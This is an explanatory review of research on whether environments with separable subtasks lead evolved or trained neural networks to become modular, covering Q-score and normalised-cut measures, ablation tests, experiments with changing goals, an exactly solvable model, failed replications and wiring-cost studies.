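# Do environments with separable structure make trained neural networks internally modular?

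## What the question means and how modularity is measured

A system is modular when it consists of parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. Organisms are modular at many scales. A person has a separate heart and liver, and within a single cell the proteins form clusters, with many interactions inside each cluster and few between clusters. Networks evolved in computer simulations to meet one fixed goal are usually not modular, even when an engineer would have split the goal into pieces. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, reported that earlier attempts to evolve modular neural networks had failed, except where the experimenters changed the goal in a carefully constructed way, let the networks learn during their lifetimes, or biased the mutations strongly towards making modules.

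One possible explanation is that a system develops internal parts that match the separate problems its environment poses. Many environments pose problems with nearly independent parts. For example, an animal has to keep warm and move around, and a colder climate doesn't necessarily have rougher ground. The idea applies equally to evolution and to the training of artificial neural networks, where the experimenter chooses the environment and can inspect every connection afterwards.

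The answer also matters in practice. Engineers do not design the inner workings of a trained neural network, so anyone who wants to know how it arrives at its outputs has to study it after training. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that people can inspect a modular system one module at a time and then combine what they learn to explain the whole. Without modules, explaining any one part requires explaining all the others too.

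An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons or nodes, with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's output affects the next neuron and in which direction. Neurons usually sit in layers: the input layer takes in the data, each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are hidden layers. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results together with a constant (the threshold, or bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the networks of Clune and colleagues, neuron $j$ has the output

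$$y_j = \tanh\Big(20\,\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_{ij}\,y_i + b_j\big)\Big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ and $b_j$ the threshold. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes the curve so steep that the neuron acts almost like a switch.

Two procedures for setting a network's weights are relevant here, evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks, scores each one on a task, makes more copies of the better ones, changes the copies at random, and repeats. Clune and colleagues used populations of 1,000 networks over 25,000 generations. In each generation, a copy had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, in addition to small random changes to its weights and thresholds. Gradient descent works on a single network.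 It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on some examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Nearly all neural networks in practical use are trained by gradient descent. Because mutations are random and change a few connections at a time, while a gradient step adjusts all the weights together, a finding about one procedure may not hold for the other.

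### What it means for an environment to be separable

Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed the field in *Modularity in Deep Learning* and concluded that there is no universally agreed definition of modularity. They treat the modularity of data, of tasks and of models separately. That distinction matters here because the question is whether modularity in the data or the task leads to modularity in the model. "Separable structure" in the environment covers three situations that researchers do not always distinguish.

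A single, fixed task may contain subtasks that a network can solve in parallel. For example, Filan and colleagues squeezed two handwritten digits side by side into one image and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum. Neurons that process the left digit can work independently of those that process the right one until the network adds the digits. Sun and Guyon call this a parallel decomposition, in contrast to a sequential one, in which one subtask requires the result of another, as when a system first finds the words in a photograph and then reads them.

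Separability can also lie in how goals change over time. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes modularly varying goals as a succession of goals in which each new one shares the same set of sub-problems with those before it. Someone who saw only one of these goals might have no reason to divide it into those sub-problems, but the succession provides one, because some parts of the problem stay the same while others, or the way they combine, keep changing.

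Finally, the separable structure can be in the data, whether or not the task has subtasks. Data often have several source variables, underlying quantities that vary from one example to the next. Sun and Guyon mention NORB, a dataset of photographs of 50 toys under 36 angles, 9 azimuths and 6 lighting conditions, which allows 97,200 combinations. Even if a network's only task is to name the toy, these variables still vary separately. Source variables can be more or less independent. If a photographer always lit the toy animals from the left and the toy cars from the right, lighting and identity would still be two variables, but a network could use either to help predict the other.

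For all three, separability is a property of the environment and does not determine whether the network is modular. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* defines a modular goal as one that a modular structure can satisfy, but evolution or training may not arrive at such a structure. In the paper's simulations, the same kind of modular goal led to modular structures under one mutation rule and non-modular structures under another.

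Much of the experimental work has used one small test problem, the retina task, which Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used in 2005 and Clune and colleagues used later. The network's eight inputs represent the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Each pixel is on or off, so each half can show 16 patterns and the whole retina 256. On each side, some of the 16 patterns count as an "object", and the list differs slightly between the two sides. Under the goal "L and R", the correct output is "true" when both sides show an object. Under "L or R", an object on either side is enough. The network's score is the share of the 256 patterns for which its output is correct.

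The task can be split because whether there is an object on the left depends only on the four left pixels. A modular network would have one group of neurons for the left half, another for the right, and a final neuron that combines their two yes-or-no answers. Changing the goal from "and" to "or" would then require changing only the final neuron, so the retina task can be used in experiments with either fixed or varying goals. Clune and colleagues also devised a version that can't be split, in which the network has to tell whether any four pixels are on, which can't be determined from either half of the retina alone.

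The retina task does not require a modular solution. The networks of Clune and colleagues had up to 8, 4 and 2 neurons in their three hidden layers, with 106 possible connections and 23 thresholds. Each of these 129 numbers could take five values, so there were about $10^{90}$ possible networks, including both modular and non-modular ones that solve the task perfectly. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a network's score whether it is modular, and they use two families of measures to assess modularity directly.

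### Modularity in the connections

Structural modularity is modularity read from the connections or weights of a network, with no regard to what the network does with them. The commonest measure is the Q score. Newman and Girvan introduced it in 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, to deal with a nuisance: an algorithm that looks for groups in a network always returns some grouping, even for a random network that has no meaningful groups. They wanted a number for how good a grouping is. The share of links that fall inside groups will not do by itself, since anyone can bring it to 100 per cent by putting all the nodes into one group. So Newman and Girvan subtracted the share that chance alone would produce. For a given division of a network into modules,

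$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^{2} \right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the whole network and $l_s$ is the number of links inside module $s$. A node's degree is how many links it has, and adding up the degrees of everything in module $s$ gives $d_s$. The squared term is approximately the chance that a link would fall inside module $s$ if every link were cut in half and the loose ends rejoined at random. Of the $2L$ ends, $d_s$ belong to module $s$, so the chance that both ends of a link are there is about $(d_s/2L)^2$. The formula scores one division of the network into modules, and the network's Q score is the highest score that any division reaches.

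For example, suppose six nodes form two triangles, with one link joining a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. There are seven links, so $L = 7$. If each triangle is a module, each has $l = 3$ links inside, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so $d = 7$. Each triangle contributes $3/7 - (7/14)^2$, or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Other divisions give a lower Q. It is 0 if all six nodes are in one module, 0.12 if one of the two bridging corners is moved to the other triangle's module, and −0.17 if every node is its own module. With $k$ modules, Q cannot exceed $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two modules.

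A Q score of 0.36 is hard to interpret because networks with no built-in modules can score higher. Newman and Girvan wrote that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* offered a rule of thumb that values above about 0.3 appear to indicate significant structure. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that this rule is unreliable. In their example, a network has 200 nodes and every pair has the same 2 per cent chance of a link, which gives about 400 links and no modules by construction. Yet the network can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 links inside each, where a random division would have about 8, and by their formulas its Q score is about 0.5. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some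 division will fit chance patterns in the links very well, and the Q score is the maximum over all divisions.

How high Q goes by chance depends on how dense the network is. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews the mathematics. In large random networks where nodes have on average one link or fewer, Q is close to 1. In denser ones, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of links per node. Recent work puts it below 3.06 divided by that square root, so a random network averaging 100 links per node would almost certainly score under 0.31. Experimenters often prune neural networks by deleting the weakest connections, and the resulting sparseness alone can raise Q.

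A raw Q should therefore be compared with the Q of random networks of the same size, with the same number of links or the same set of weights, using the best division found for each network. Comparing it with random divisions of the same network is too weak a test. McDiarmid and Skerman show that a random division into equally likely groups has a negative Q on average in every network with at least one link, so almost any division someone finds would score higher.

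Q has a second weakness, which shows up even in the two triangles. Suppose they form a separate island in a larger network. If the whole network has at least 25 links, the division with the highest Q puts both triangles in one module. McDiarmid and Skerman give the general rule for this resolution limit, under which the best division never breaks up an island with fewer than $\sqrt{2L}$ links. Maximizing Q can therefore miss small modules in a large network. The location of the modules is also more sensitive to small changes in the network than the score is. Deleting the single link between the triangles turns them into two islands, which every best division separates, but the value of Q changes by less than $2/L$.

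Studies of trained neural networks often use a different structural measure, the normalised cut. Filan and colleagues define it as follows. Divide the neurons into clusters. For each cluster, add up the weights of all the links that leave it, and divide by the cluster's volume, which is the sum of the weighted degrees of its neurons. Then add the results over all clusters:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

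where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight between cluster $X_i$ and everything outside it. A low value means a modular network, the reverse of Q. For the two triangles, one link leaves each cluster and each has a volume of 7, so the normalised cut is 2/7, or about 0.29. An evenly wired network with twelve equal clusters would score about 11. Finding the very best division is computationally intractable for large networks, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method, spectral clustering, and compare the outcome with 50 versions of the same network in which they have shuffled the weights within each layer. The shuffled versions have the same weights in different places. If the trained network has a lower cut than they do, the arrangement of the weights must be responsible.

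Both measures require first converting the neural network into a plain network of links, which loses information. Filan and colleagues use the absolute values of the weights, so a strong inhibiting (negative) connection counts the same as a strong exciting (positive) one, and they leave out the thresholds.

### Modularity in what the parts do

Functional modularity is judged by what the parts of a network do. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which applies concepts from neuroscience to artificial networks, uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently draws on only one part of a system, and "modularity" when that specialisation is very pronounced.

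The basic test is ablation. The experimenter switches off a group of neurons by setting their outputs to zero or to an average value, then measures what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists have long drawn the same kind of inference from brain injuries, and some machine-learning papers call the procedure lesioning. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an ideally modular network as one in which every subtask is necessary for good performance on the whole task, only one group of neurons carries out each subtask, and each group carries out only one. Removing any group from such a network does harm, but harm alone doesn't show that a network is modular, because removing enough neurons from almost any network does some harm. Hod and colleagues therefore compare each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the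 same layer.

Even in a well-controlled ablation, switching off group A can ruin task X and spare task Y either because A is the module for X or because X is the harder task and suffers first from any damage. Much of this doubt is removed if ablating another group, B, harms Y and spares X, since that would not happen if X were merely more delicate. This pattern is called a double dissociation. The classic case comes from nineteenth-century neurology. Paul Broca had patients who could understand speech but hardly produce it, while Carl Wernicke had patients who spoke fluently, though in a jumble, and could not understand speech. The two groups had damage in different areas of the brain.

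This kind of test is hard to apply to the retina task because the network has one output, which combines both halves, so there are no separate left and right scores to compare before and after an ablation. Clune and colleagues used two substitutes. They checked whether the division with the highest Q put the left and right pixels into different modules, and they looked for pairs of neurons whose outputs give the left and right answers without error. They describe the first check as a test of functional modularity, but it depends only on the connections, whereas the second depends on what neurons compute.

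Structural and functional measures can give different results, even in a network of eight neurons. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right, and each neuron outputs the weighted sum of what it receives. On the left, $x$ feeds two hidden neurons with weight 1, and an output neuron adds them to give $2x$. On the right, $y$ feeds two hidden neurons, $b_1$ and $b_2$, with weights 1 and −1, and a second output neuron computes $b_1 - b_2 = 2y$. The two sides are unconnected and have four links each, so Q is 0.5, the maximum for two modules. Suppose we then add links from $x$ to $b_1$ and $b_2$, both with weight 1. Now $b_1 = x + y$ and $b_2 = x - y$, but the contributions from $x$ cancel in the output, which is still $b_1 - b_2 = 2y$. The new links make the network structurally less modular. For the division into left and right, Q drops to 0.3 and the normalised cut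 rises from 0 to 0.4. Yet ablating each side in turn still gives a perfect double dissociation, so by this functional measure the network is as modular as before. This result depends on how much is ablated. If only $b_1$ is switched off, the contributions from $x$ no longer cancel, and the right-hand output becomes $y - x$.

The opposite mismatch is probably more troublesome in practice. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an experiment on it, using networks made of two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and an adjustable fraction of the possible connections between them. Each half received a picture of one digit. The network had to return one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so the halves needed to exchange only whether their digit was odd or even. Because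 neither half was trained separately to identify its own digit, Béna and Goodman measured specialisation indirectly, in three ways. They retrained a small readout behind a bottleneck of five neurons; they found the 5 per cent of weights that best identified one digit and noted which half those weights lay in; and they measured how similar a half's activity remained when only the other half's digit changed.

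All three measures gave broadly similar results. At a Q of 0.35, which here means that about 18 per cent of the possible connections between the halves exist, the halves could show little or no specialisation. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. The experiment used one easy task, and the experimenters imposed the wiring rather than letting it evolve or emerge through training. The result still shows that a fairly high Q does not establish functional specialisation, since a modest number of connections can carry all the information each half needs to do the other's work.

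Treating the neuron as the smallest piece of a network can also hide separate structure. In the eight-neuron example, both $b_1 = x + y$ and $b_2 = x - y$ respond to both inputs, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The sum of the two outputs depends only on $x$ and their difference only on $y$, so the two variables occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions in the layer's activity. Replacing both outputs with their average removes all information about $y$ from the pair and leaves $x$ intact. An experimenter who ablated either neuron instead would disturb the pair's information about both variables, and might conclude that the two are entangled. Finding the separate subspaces requires removing directions instead of neurons.

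## Simulated evolution under changing goals

*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) is the best-known evidence that a separable environment can produce a modular system. In it, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. Both were non-modular when the goal stayed the same but became modular when selection alternated between two goals built from the same subtasks.

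A logic circuit computes a true or false output from true or false inputs. These circuits consisted of NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true. Enough NAND gates can compute any logical function. The circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and one goal was "(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)", where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal combined the same two XOR subtasks with OR instead of AND.

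Kashtan and colleagues later published a typical circuit from each condition. The circuit evolved under the fixed AND goal had 10 gates and no separate parts. The circuit evolved under a goal that switched every 20 generations had 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one that combined their outputs. When the goal changed, a few mutations rewired the combining module but did not change the XOR modules.

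The modular circuit's extra gate helps explain why evolution under a fixed goal does not produce it. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually need slightly fewer gates. According to Kashtan and colleagues, even a population that starts with a modular solution soon loses it under a fixed goal. There are so many ways to connect the modules that evolution can almost always find one that improves fitness.

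Kashtan and Alon evolved neural networks on the retina task. Networks that evolved under "L and R" alone mixed inputs from the two halves of the retina. When the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", the networks developed one module for the left half, one for the right half, and a small final part that computed "and" or "or". They measured modularity with a Q score rescaled so that a random network gets about 0 and the most modular network possible gets 1.

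*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, reports that modularity did not emerge when the environment varied at random, so change alone is not enough to produce it. The review also reports that modularity declined once the goals stopped varying.

Changing goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan and colleagues define the speed-up as the number of generations a population needs to solve a fixed goal, divided by the number it needs when that goal alternates with related ones. In the logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long to reach had about five times the speed-up.

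### Why switching could favour modules

Many different networks can solve a given goal perfectly. While the goal stays the same, selection for performance doesn't favor any of them over the others, so the population drifts among them. When the goal switches, these networks score worse, and the lineages that need the fewest mutations to solve the new goal take over. The same happens when the goal switches back. After many switches, the survivors are networks that solve one goal and are only a few mutations away from solving the other. Kashtan and Alon describe such networks as lying in a region with "fitness peaks for each of the goals in close proximity", and they suggest that this region corresponds to modular networks. A modular retina network would belong there because changing "and" to "or" affects only its final neuron.

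Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found evidence for the first part of this explanation. They compared the effects of single mutations on populations that had evolved under fixed and changing goals. Fixed-goal populations were near the middle of the set of solutions to their goal, where many mutations make no difference. Populations with changing goals were at the edge, close to solutions to goals they had met before.

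A population can also face a new goal by moving to a new place. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* reports simulations of four localities with 1,000 circuits each and some migration between neighbours. When all four localities had the same goal, the circuits were non-modular and as small as possible. When the localities had different goals with shared subtasks, and populations sometimes went extinct, the circuits became modular.

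It is less certain that nearby solutions will be modular. Switching between goals selects for networks that can adapt in a few mutations, and modularity is only one way to achieve that. Parter and colleagues found pairs of non-modular goals whose solutions were only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between these goals adapted quickly at each switch but did not evolve modular networks.

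### An exactly solvable model

The 2009 model of Kashtan and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand. The evolving system is a table of weights, the matrix $A$, that turns a list of inputs $v$ into a list of outputs $Av$. The entry $a_{ij}$ sets how much input $j$ contributes to output $i$. A goal consists of one or more input lists, each with the output list $u$ that it should produce. For a goal with one such pair, the fitness of the system is

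$$F(A) = F_0 - |Av-u|^2 - \varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2.$$

$F_0$ is the highest possible benefit. The next term is the squared distance between the actual and desired outputs, and the last term is a penalty on large weights. The constant $\varepsilon$ is small because correct outputs matter much more than small weights. The system is modular if its inputs and outputs fall into groups and each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. With two inputs and two outputs, this means $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ are zero.

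Suppose the first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The first output is correct whenever $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$. The modular choice, 1 and 0, satisfies this, but so does ½ and ½, which has a smaller penalty because the squares of the weights add up to ½ instead of 1. The fittest system is therefore non-modular. (A penalty on the number of weights in use would favour the modular choice.) The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires $a_{11}-a_{12}=1$. The solution with the smallest penalty is ½ and −½, which is also non-modular. The only weights that satisfy both equations are 1 and 0. The same reasoning applies to the second output, so a system that has to meet both goals in turn ends up modular.

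The model also explains the speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues assume that each weight changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness function, which is the same rule as gradient descent with the sign reversed. Under the first goal, in suitable units of time,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a_{11}+a_{12}) = 4-2(2+\varepsilon)(a_{11}+a_{12}),$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a_{11}-a_{12}) = -2\varepsilon(a_{11}-a_{12}).$$

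The sum of the two weights determines whether the output is correct, while their difference affects only the cost. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the sum approaches its final value with a time constant of about 0.25, while the difference has a time constant of 50, about 200 times as long. The system therefore reaches a correct solution quickly, then moves slowly along the line of correct solutions towards the one with the lowest cost.

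Now suppose the goals switch very rapidly and each applies half the time. What matters then is the average fitness over both goals. For the first output, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a_{11}+a_{12}-1)^2+\tfrac12(a_{11}-a_{12}-1)^2=(a_{11}-1)^2+a_{12}^2.$$

With the penalty included, the best values are exactly 0 for $a_{12}$ and $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.99, for $a_{11}$. Both weights approach these values with a time constant of about 0.5, so the system settles about 100 times faster than under the fixed goal. There is no longer a slow direction, because moving along the line of solutions to one goal moves the weights away from the solutions to the other. The speed-up is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so it is largest when the fixed goal takes longest.

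If the switching stops and only the first goal remains, the system slowly loses its modularity. With $\varepsilon$ still at 0.01, the two weights change from about 1 and 0 to about 0.7 and 0.3 after 50 units of time. The system meets the goal equally well throughout, but the penalty on its weights falls. Kashtan and colleagues found the same trade-off in an example with three inputs, where the penalty is $5\varepsilon$ for the modular matrix and $3.7\varepsilon$ for the best non-modular one.

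In systems with more than two inputs, two randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common, and switching between them leaves the weights near a compromise that works poorly for both. When two non-modular goals happen to share a non-modular solution, the system converges on it quickly, so fast convergence is not evidence of modularity.

In this model, combining both input-output pairs into a single fixed goal would produce the same modular matrix, because the two equations would still have only one solution. This weakens the model as an argument for changing goals. The system becomes modular because it has enough examples to rule out the alternatives, and switching goals is one way to provide them. This can't be the whole explanation for the retina task, where no network can satisfy both "and" and "or" at once. If only the left side shows an object, one goal requires "false" and the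 other "true", so the network has to change at every switch.

Kashtan and colleagues also studied a variant closer to that situation, in which the two goals require slightly different modules. The weights quickly became modular and then moved back and forth between two similar modular matrices. This requires each goal to last long enough for the weights to move from one matrix to the other, but not so long that they start drifting towards a non-modular solution with smaller weights.

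### New goals built from familiar subtasks

Evolved systems that have adapted only to the goals they have met should have no advantage when a new goal appears. Parter and colleagues tested this with logic circuits and with RNA molecules, which fold into shapes determined by their sequences. One of the circuits' goals was "(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)". The others replaced one XOR with EQ, which is true when its two inputs are equal. The goal switched every 20 generations in runs of 100,000. The RNA molecules had to fold into a cloverleaf shape or a variant in which an open loop replaced one of the hairpins.

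Within a few thousand generations, the populations could often adapt to a familiar goal in a single generation, with one or two mutations, even though about half of a circuit's answers had to change. Populations evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to a new goal with the same kinds of subtask.

Parter and colleagues then started with equal numbers of individuals from fixed-goal and changing-goal populations, gave them a goal that neither population had faced, and recorded whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar subtasks in a new way, the descendants of the changing-goal population won in about 75 per cent of the runs with circuits and 68 per cent of those with RNA. When one of the component functions was unfamiliar, such as an AND in place of an XOR, the changing-goal circuits won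 about 70 per cent of the contests across 20 goals, but changing-goal RNA populations had no significant advantage with unfamiliar parts. When the new goal was a randomly chosen logical function, circuits from the two backgrounds were equally likely to win, so the benefit was limited to goals that divided in the same way as the earlier ones.

The circuits are the better evidence on modularity, because a circuit can solve a modular goal with or without modules, whereas any RNA molecule that folds into the required shape has that shape's modules by definition. Parter and colleagues also measured how much a mutation in one module changed the behaviour of the others. The median effect, on a normalised scale, was 0.01 for circuits evolved under changing goals and 0.04 for those evolved under a fixed goal. This suggests that the modules were separate in function as well as wiring.

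These properties lasted only while the goal kept changing. When the experimenters held the goal constant and penalised circuits for each gate beyond ten, the circuits lost much of their capacity for useful variation within a few tens of generations.

### What counts as a modular change of goal

A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to define modular changes of goal more generally. Callum McDougall collected the team's posts in *Selection Theorems* (2022). The team calls a change of goal modular if there are two possible networks, one that does well on the old goal and one that does well on the new goal, whose weights and thresholds are identical except inside a single module. For simplicity, "doing well" means reaching the lowest possible error. The retina task's switch between "and" and "or" meets this definition.

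The team initially argued that evolution should produce such networks because they would adapt faster when the goal changes. A typical tangled network might have to change almost all its parameters. If a modular network has to change only one module, and that module contains a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions.

One reader objected that a large network can satisfy the definition trivially. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and 100 of them are enough to solve either of two unrelated goals. Someone could build one network for each goal, using the same 100 parameters for the solution and giving the other 900 the same values in both. The two networks would then differ only in those 100 parameters, so the change of goal would count as modular even though the goals shared no subtasks.

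The reader suggested two repairs and saw problems with both. One is to treat a change as more modular if it affects a smaller share of the parameters, but this would mostly measure how few parameters the easier goal needs. The other is to remove the idle parameters before applying the definition, but this requires a test for which parameters are idle, and the wrong test could be easy to exploit. The team accepted the objection and thought the second repair more promising. They suggested that the information a module shares with the network's output might show whether the module is relevant.

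Defining modularity from the goals alone avoids the problem of idle parameters. For their logic circuits, Parter and colleagues counted a goal as modular if it had the form $f(g(x,y),h(w,z))$, where $g$ and $h$ use separate pairs of inputs and $f$ combines their results. In their solvable model, Kashtan and colleagues required the inputs and outputs to divide into independent groups. These definitions are precise, but each covers only one kind of system. The definition for the solvable model also has a trivial case, since with only two inputs and two outputs it counts every goal with a single input-output pair as modular.

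### Attempts to repeat the neural-network result

In 2013, Clune and colleagues repeated the changing-goals experiment on the retina task with a different evolutionary algorithm, and modularity did appear. At the most effective switching rate, the networks were about as modular as those evolved under a fixed goal with a penalty on connections, which had a median Q of 0.42. The median was 0.18 under a fixed goal without that penalty. The effect of changing goals was weak when they changed too slowly.

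The effect also seems to depend on the kind of network. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) noted that it can fail to appear in some kinds. Two of the studies they cite for this point used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a compact rule for generating the connections instead of evolving each connection separately.

The AI Safety Camp team's attempt to reproduce the 2005 result mostly failed. Their networks evolved under a goal that alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", as in the 2005 experiment, but were as non-modular as networks that evolved under a fixed goal. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the way parents were selected did not change the outcome. The team used simpler selection schemes than Kashtan and Alon's, arguing that an effect as general as the 2005 paper proposed shouldn't depend on such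 details. When they reported the result, they were working on a closer replication and had not tried the logic circuits.

McDougall's team suggested that repeating the same switch many times might be the problem. Some non-modular networks may, by chance, need even fewer changes than a modular network to turn "and" into "or". Selection could then favour these networks, even though they would adapt poorly to other changes. The team also suggested a simpler explanation, that their evolutionary algorithm could not find the modular solutions at all.

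Other experiments are evidence against the first explanation as a general account. Clune and colleagues alternated between the same two goals and did get modular networks. Parter and colleagues evolved logic circuits on only a few goals, yet the circuits adapted faster to combinations they had never encountered, which would be unexpected if they were tuned to particular switches. The explanation could still be right for some algorithms or network types. On present evidence, the failed replication mainly shows that the neural-network result is sensitive to the set-up. The logic-circuit result is more consistent, but Kashtan and Alon co-wrote the 2008 paper with Parter, so it is not an independent replication.

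As a remedy, the team proposed an experiment in which goals never repeat. The experimenter would draw each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same subtasks. A network tuned to one particular switch between goals would then gain no lasting advantage, and modular networks might be the only good solutions left. The team recognised that evolution might instead fail to find any good solution under so much change, and they had not shown that the remedy would work.

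The retina task would need to be altered for this because it has too few possible goals. If the left and right subtasks stay the same, there are only 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into a third, and only 10 of them depend on both answers. Switching goals every 20 generations would use up all 10 in 200 generations. The team suggested a task with many more possible goals, in which a network trained by gradient descent recognises two digits and returns a weighted sum of them, with weights that keep changing. They also encouraged others to repeat the logic-circuit experiment and reported that Kashtan still had the original 2005 code and seemed happy to share it.

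Even a successful replication would not show how often this process occurs in nature. Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change fast enough to have much effect. In their simulations, a penalty on connections produced modular networks even when the goal stayed the same.

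## Wiring costs and other causes of modularity in simulated evolution

A nerve fibre takes material to build and maintain, and it takes up space. Every signal along it uses energy, and a longer fibre delays the signal more. Clune and colleagues tested the idea that selection for fewer and shorter connections might produce modules as a side effect, which they trace to the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. They used the retina task with the fixed goal "L and R".

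They evolved two groups of networks, with 50 runs in each. Selection in one group depended only on the share of correct answers, while selection in the other also depended on a connection cost. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the hidden neurons placed to minimize that sum. Correct answers still mattered more, because the algorithm used the cost in only a quarter of its comparisons between networks.

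The wiring cost raised the median Q from 0.18 to 0.42, and the modules often matched the task. The division with the highest Q put the left and right pixels into different modules in 56 per cent of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one. A random division of eight pixels into two groups of four has a 1 in 35 chance of separating left from right. In 39 per cent of the runs with a cost, and in none without one, the network also contained a pair of neurons that gave the left and right answers without error.

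The networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better. Their median score was perfect, against 98 per cent for the others, possibly because a network with fewer connections has fewer parameters to tune. Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at every level of modularity, but among those with lower connection costs, modularity tended to rise as cost fell.

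When Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the pixels, the median Q was still 0.35, not significantly lower than before. This suggests that the cost, which was higher for longer connections, did not group the left pixels together just because they were next to each other. A cost based on the number of connections instead of their length also produced modularity. Modularity did not appear when they rewarded a random number in place of low cost, or when they made mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one. The change to mutations did not even reduce the number of connections. Outside the retina task, networks that had to compute five separate XORs developed separate modules for them in nearly every run when connections had a cost. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review, describes a similar effect in evolved designs for communication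 networks on computer chips.

Clune and colleagues tested how fast the networks could adapt by changing the goal for 50 perfect networks from each group. Switching from "and" to "or" took a median of 3 generations with a wiring cost and 65 without. Switching from "or" to "and" took a median of 12 generations with the cost and 222.5 without.

Modularity may not be the only reason modular networks adapt faster. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2018), in *Evolving morphology automatically reformulates the problem of designing modular control*, point out that modular networks tend to have fewer connections, so evolution may adapt them faster because it has less to search. Hierarchy may also contribute. In the logic problems of *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a connection cost made networks hierarchical as well as modular, and hierarchy helped networks adapt even when the experimenters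 selected against modularity.

Combining the cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

### Tasks that do not split

A wiring cost can raise Q even when the task has no separate parts, so it does not work only by exposing the structure of the task. Clune and colleagues tested the cost on their version of the retina task that cannot be split. Networks with the cost again had a higher Q than networks without it, although their Q was lower than on the ordinary, separable retina task.

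A higher Q is weak evidence of modules here, because sparse networks score higher by chance. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) generated 3,000 random ten-node networks with 20 links each, and 3,000 with 50 links each. Neither set had any built-in modules, but the average Q was 0.278 for the sparse networks and 0.135 for the dense ones. Espinosa-Soto then compared each network with 1,000 randomly rewired versions that had the same number of links at every node, and expressed its Q as the number of standard deviations above their average. On this score, both sets averaged close to zero.

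Clune and colleagues used the uncorrected Q, so some or all of the increase on the unsplittable task could be due to sparseness. The same problem affects their scores on the ordinary retina task, but the pairs of neurons with perfect left and right answers provide separate evidence there, because sparseness alone would not make a neuron compute the correct answer.

Connection costs can fall without modularity rising. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems. Their connection costs fell during evolution, while their modularity stayed within a narrow, intermediate range.

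Pressure for sparse wiring can hinder evolution when a task does not split into separate parts. Bernatskiy and Bongard study this with a simulated robot made of stacked segments. A motor turns each segment relative to the one below, and the robot has to aim a pointer on each segment at that segment's own target. If each segment carries a sensor that measures its own aiming error, the controller can consist of completely separate modules, each with one connection from a segment's sensor to its motor. If all the target sensors are on the fixed base, the controller has to work out where each segment is pointing, which depends on the angles of all the segments below it. Bernatskiy and Bongard had shown in earlier work that any controller that solves this second version perfectly must be fully connected, and that evolution reduces the error much more slowly than in the first. They had also found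 that a stronger bias towards sparse networks can make some control tasks much harder to solve. The pointing task is the same in both versions, so whether a problem is separable can depend on the body as well as the environment.

### One network that has to hold several patterns

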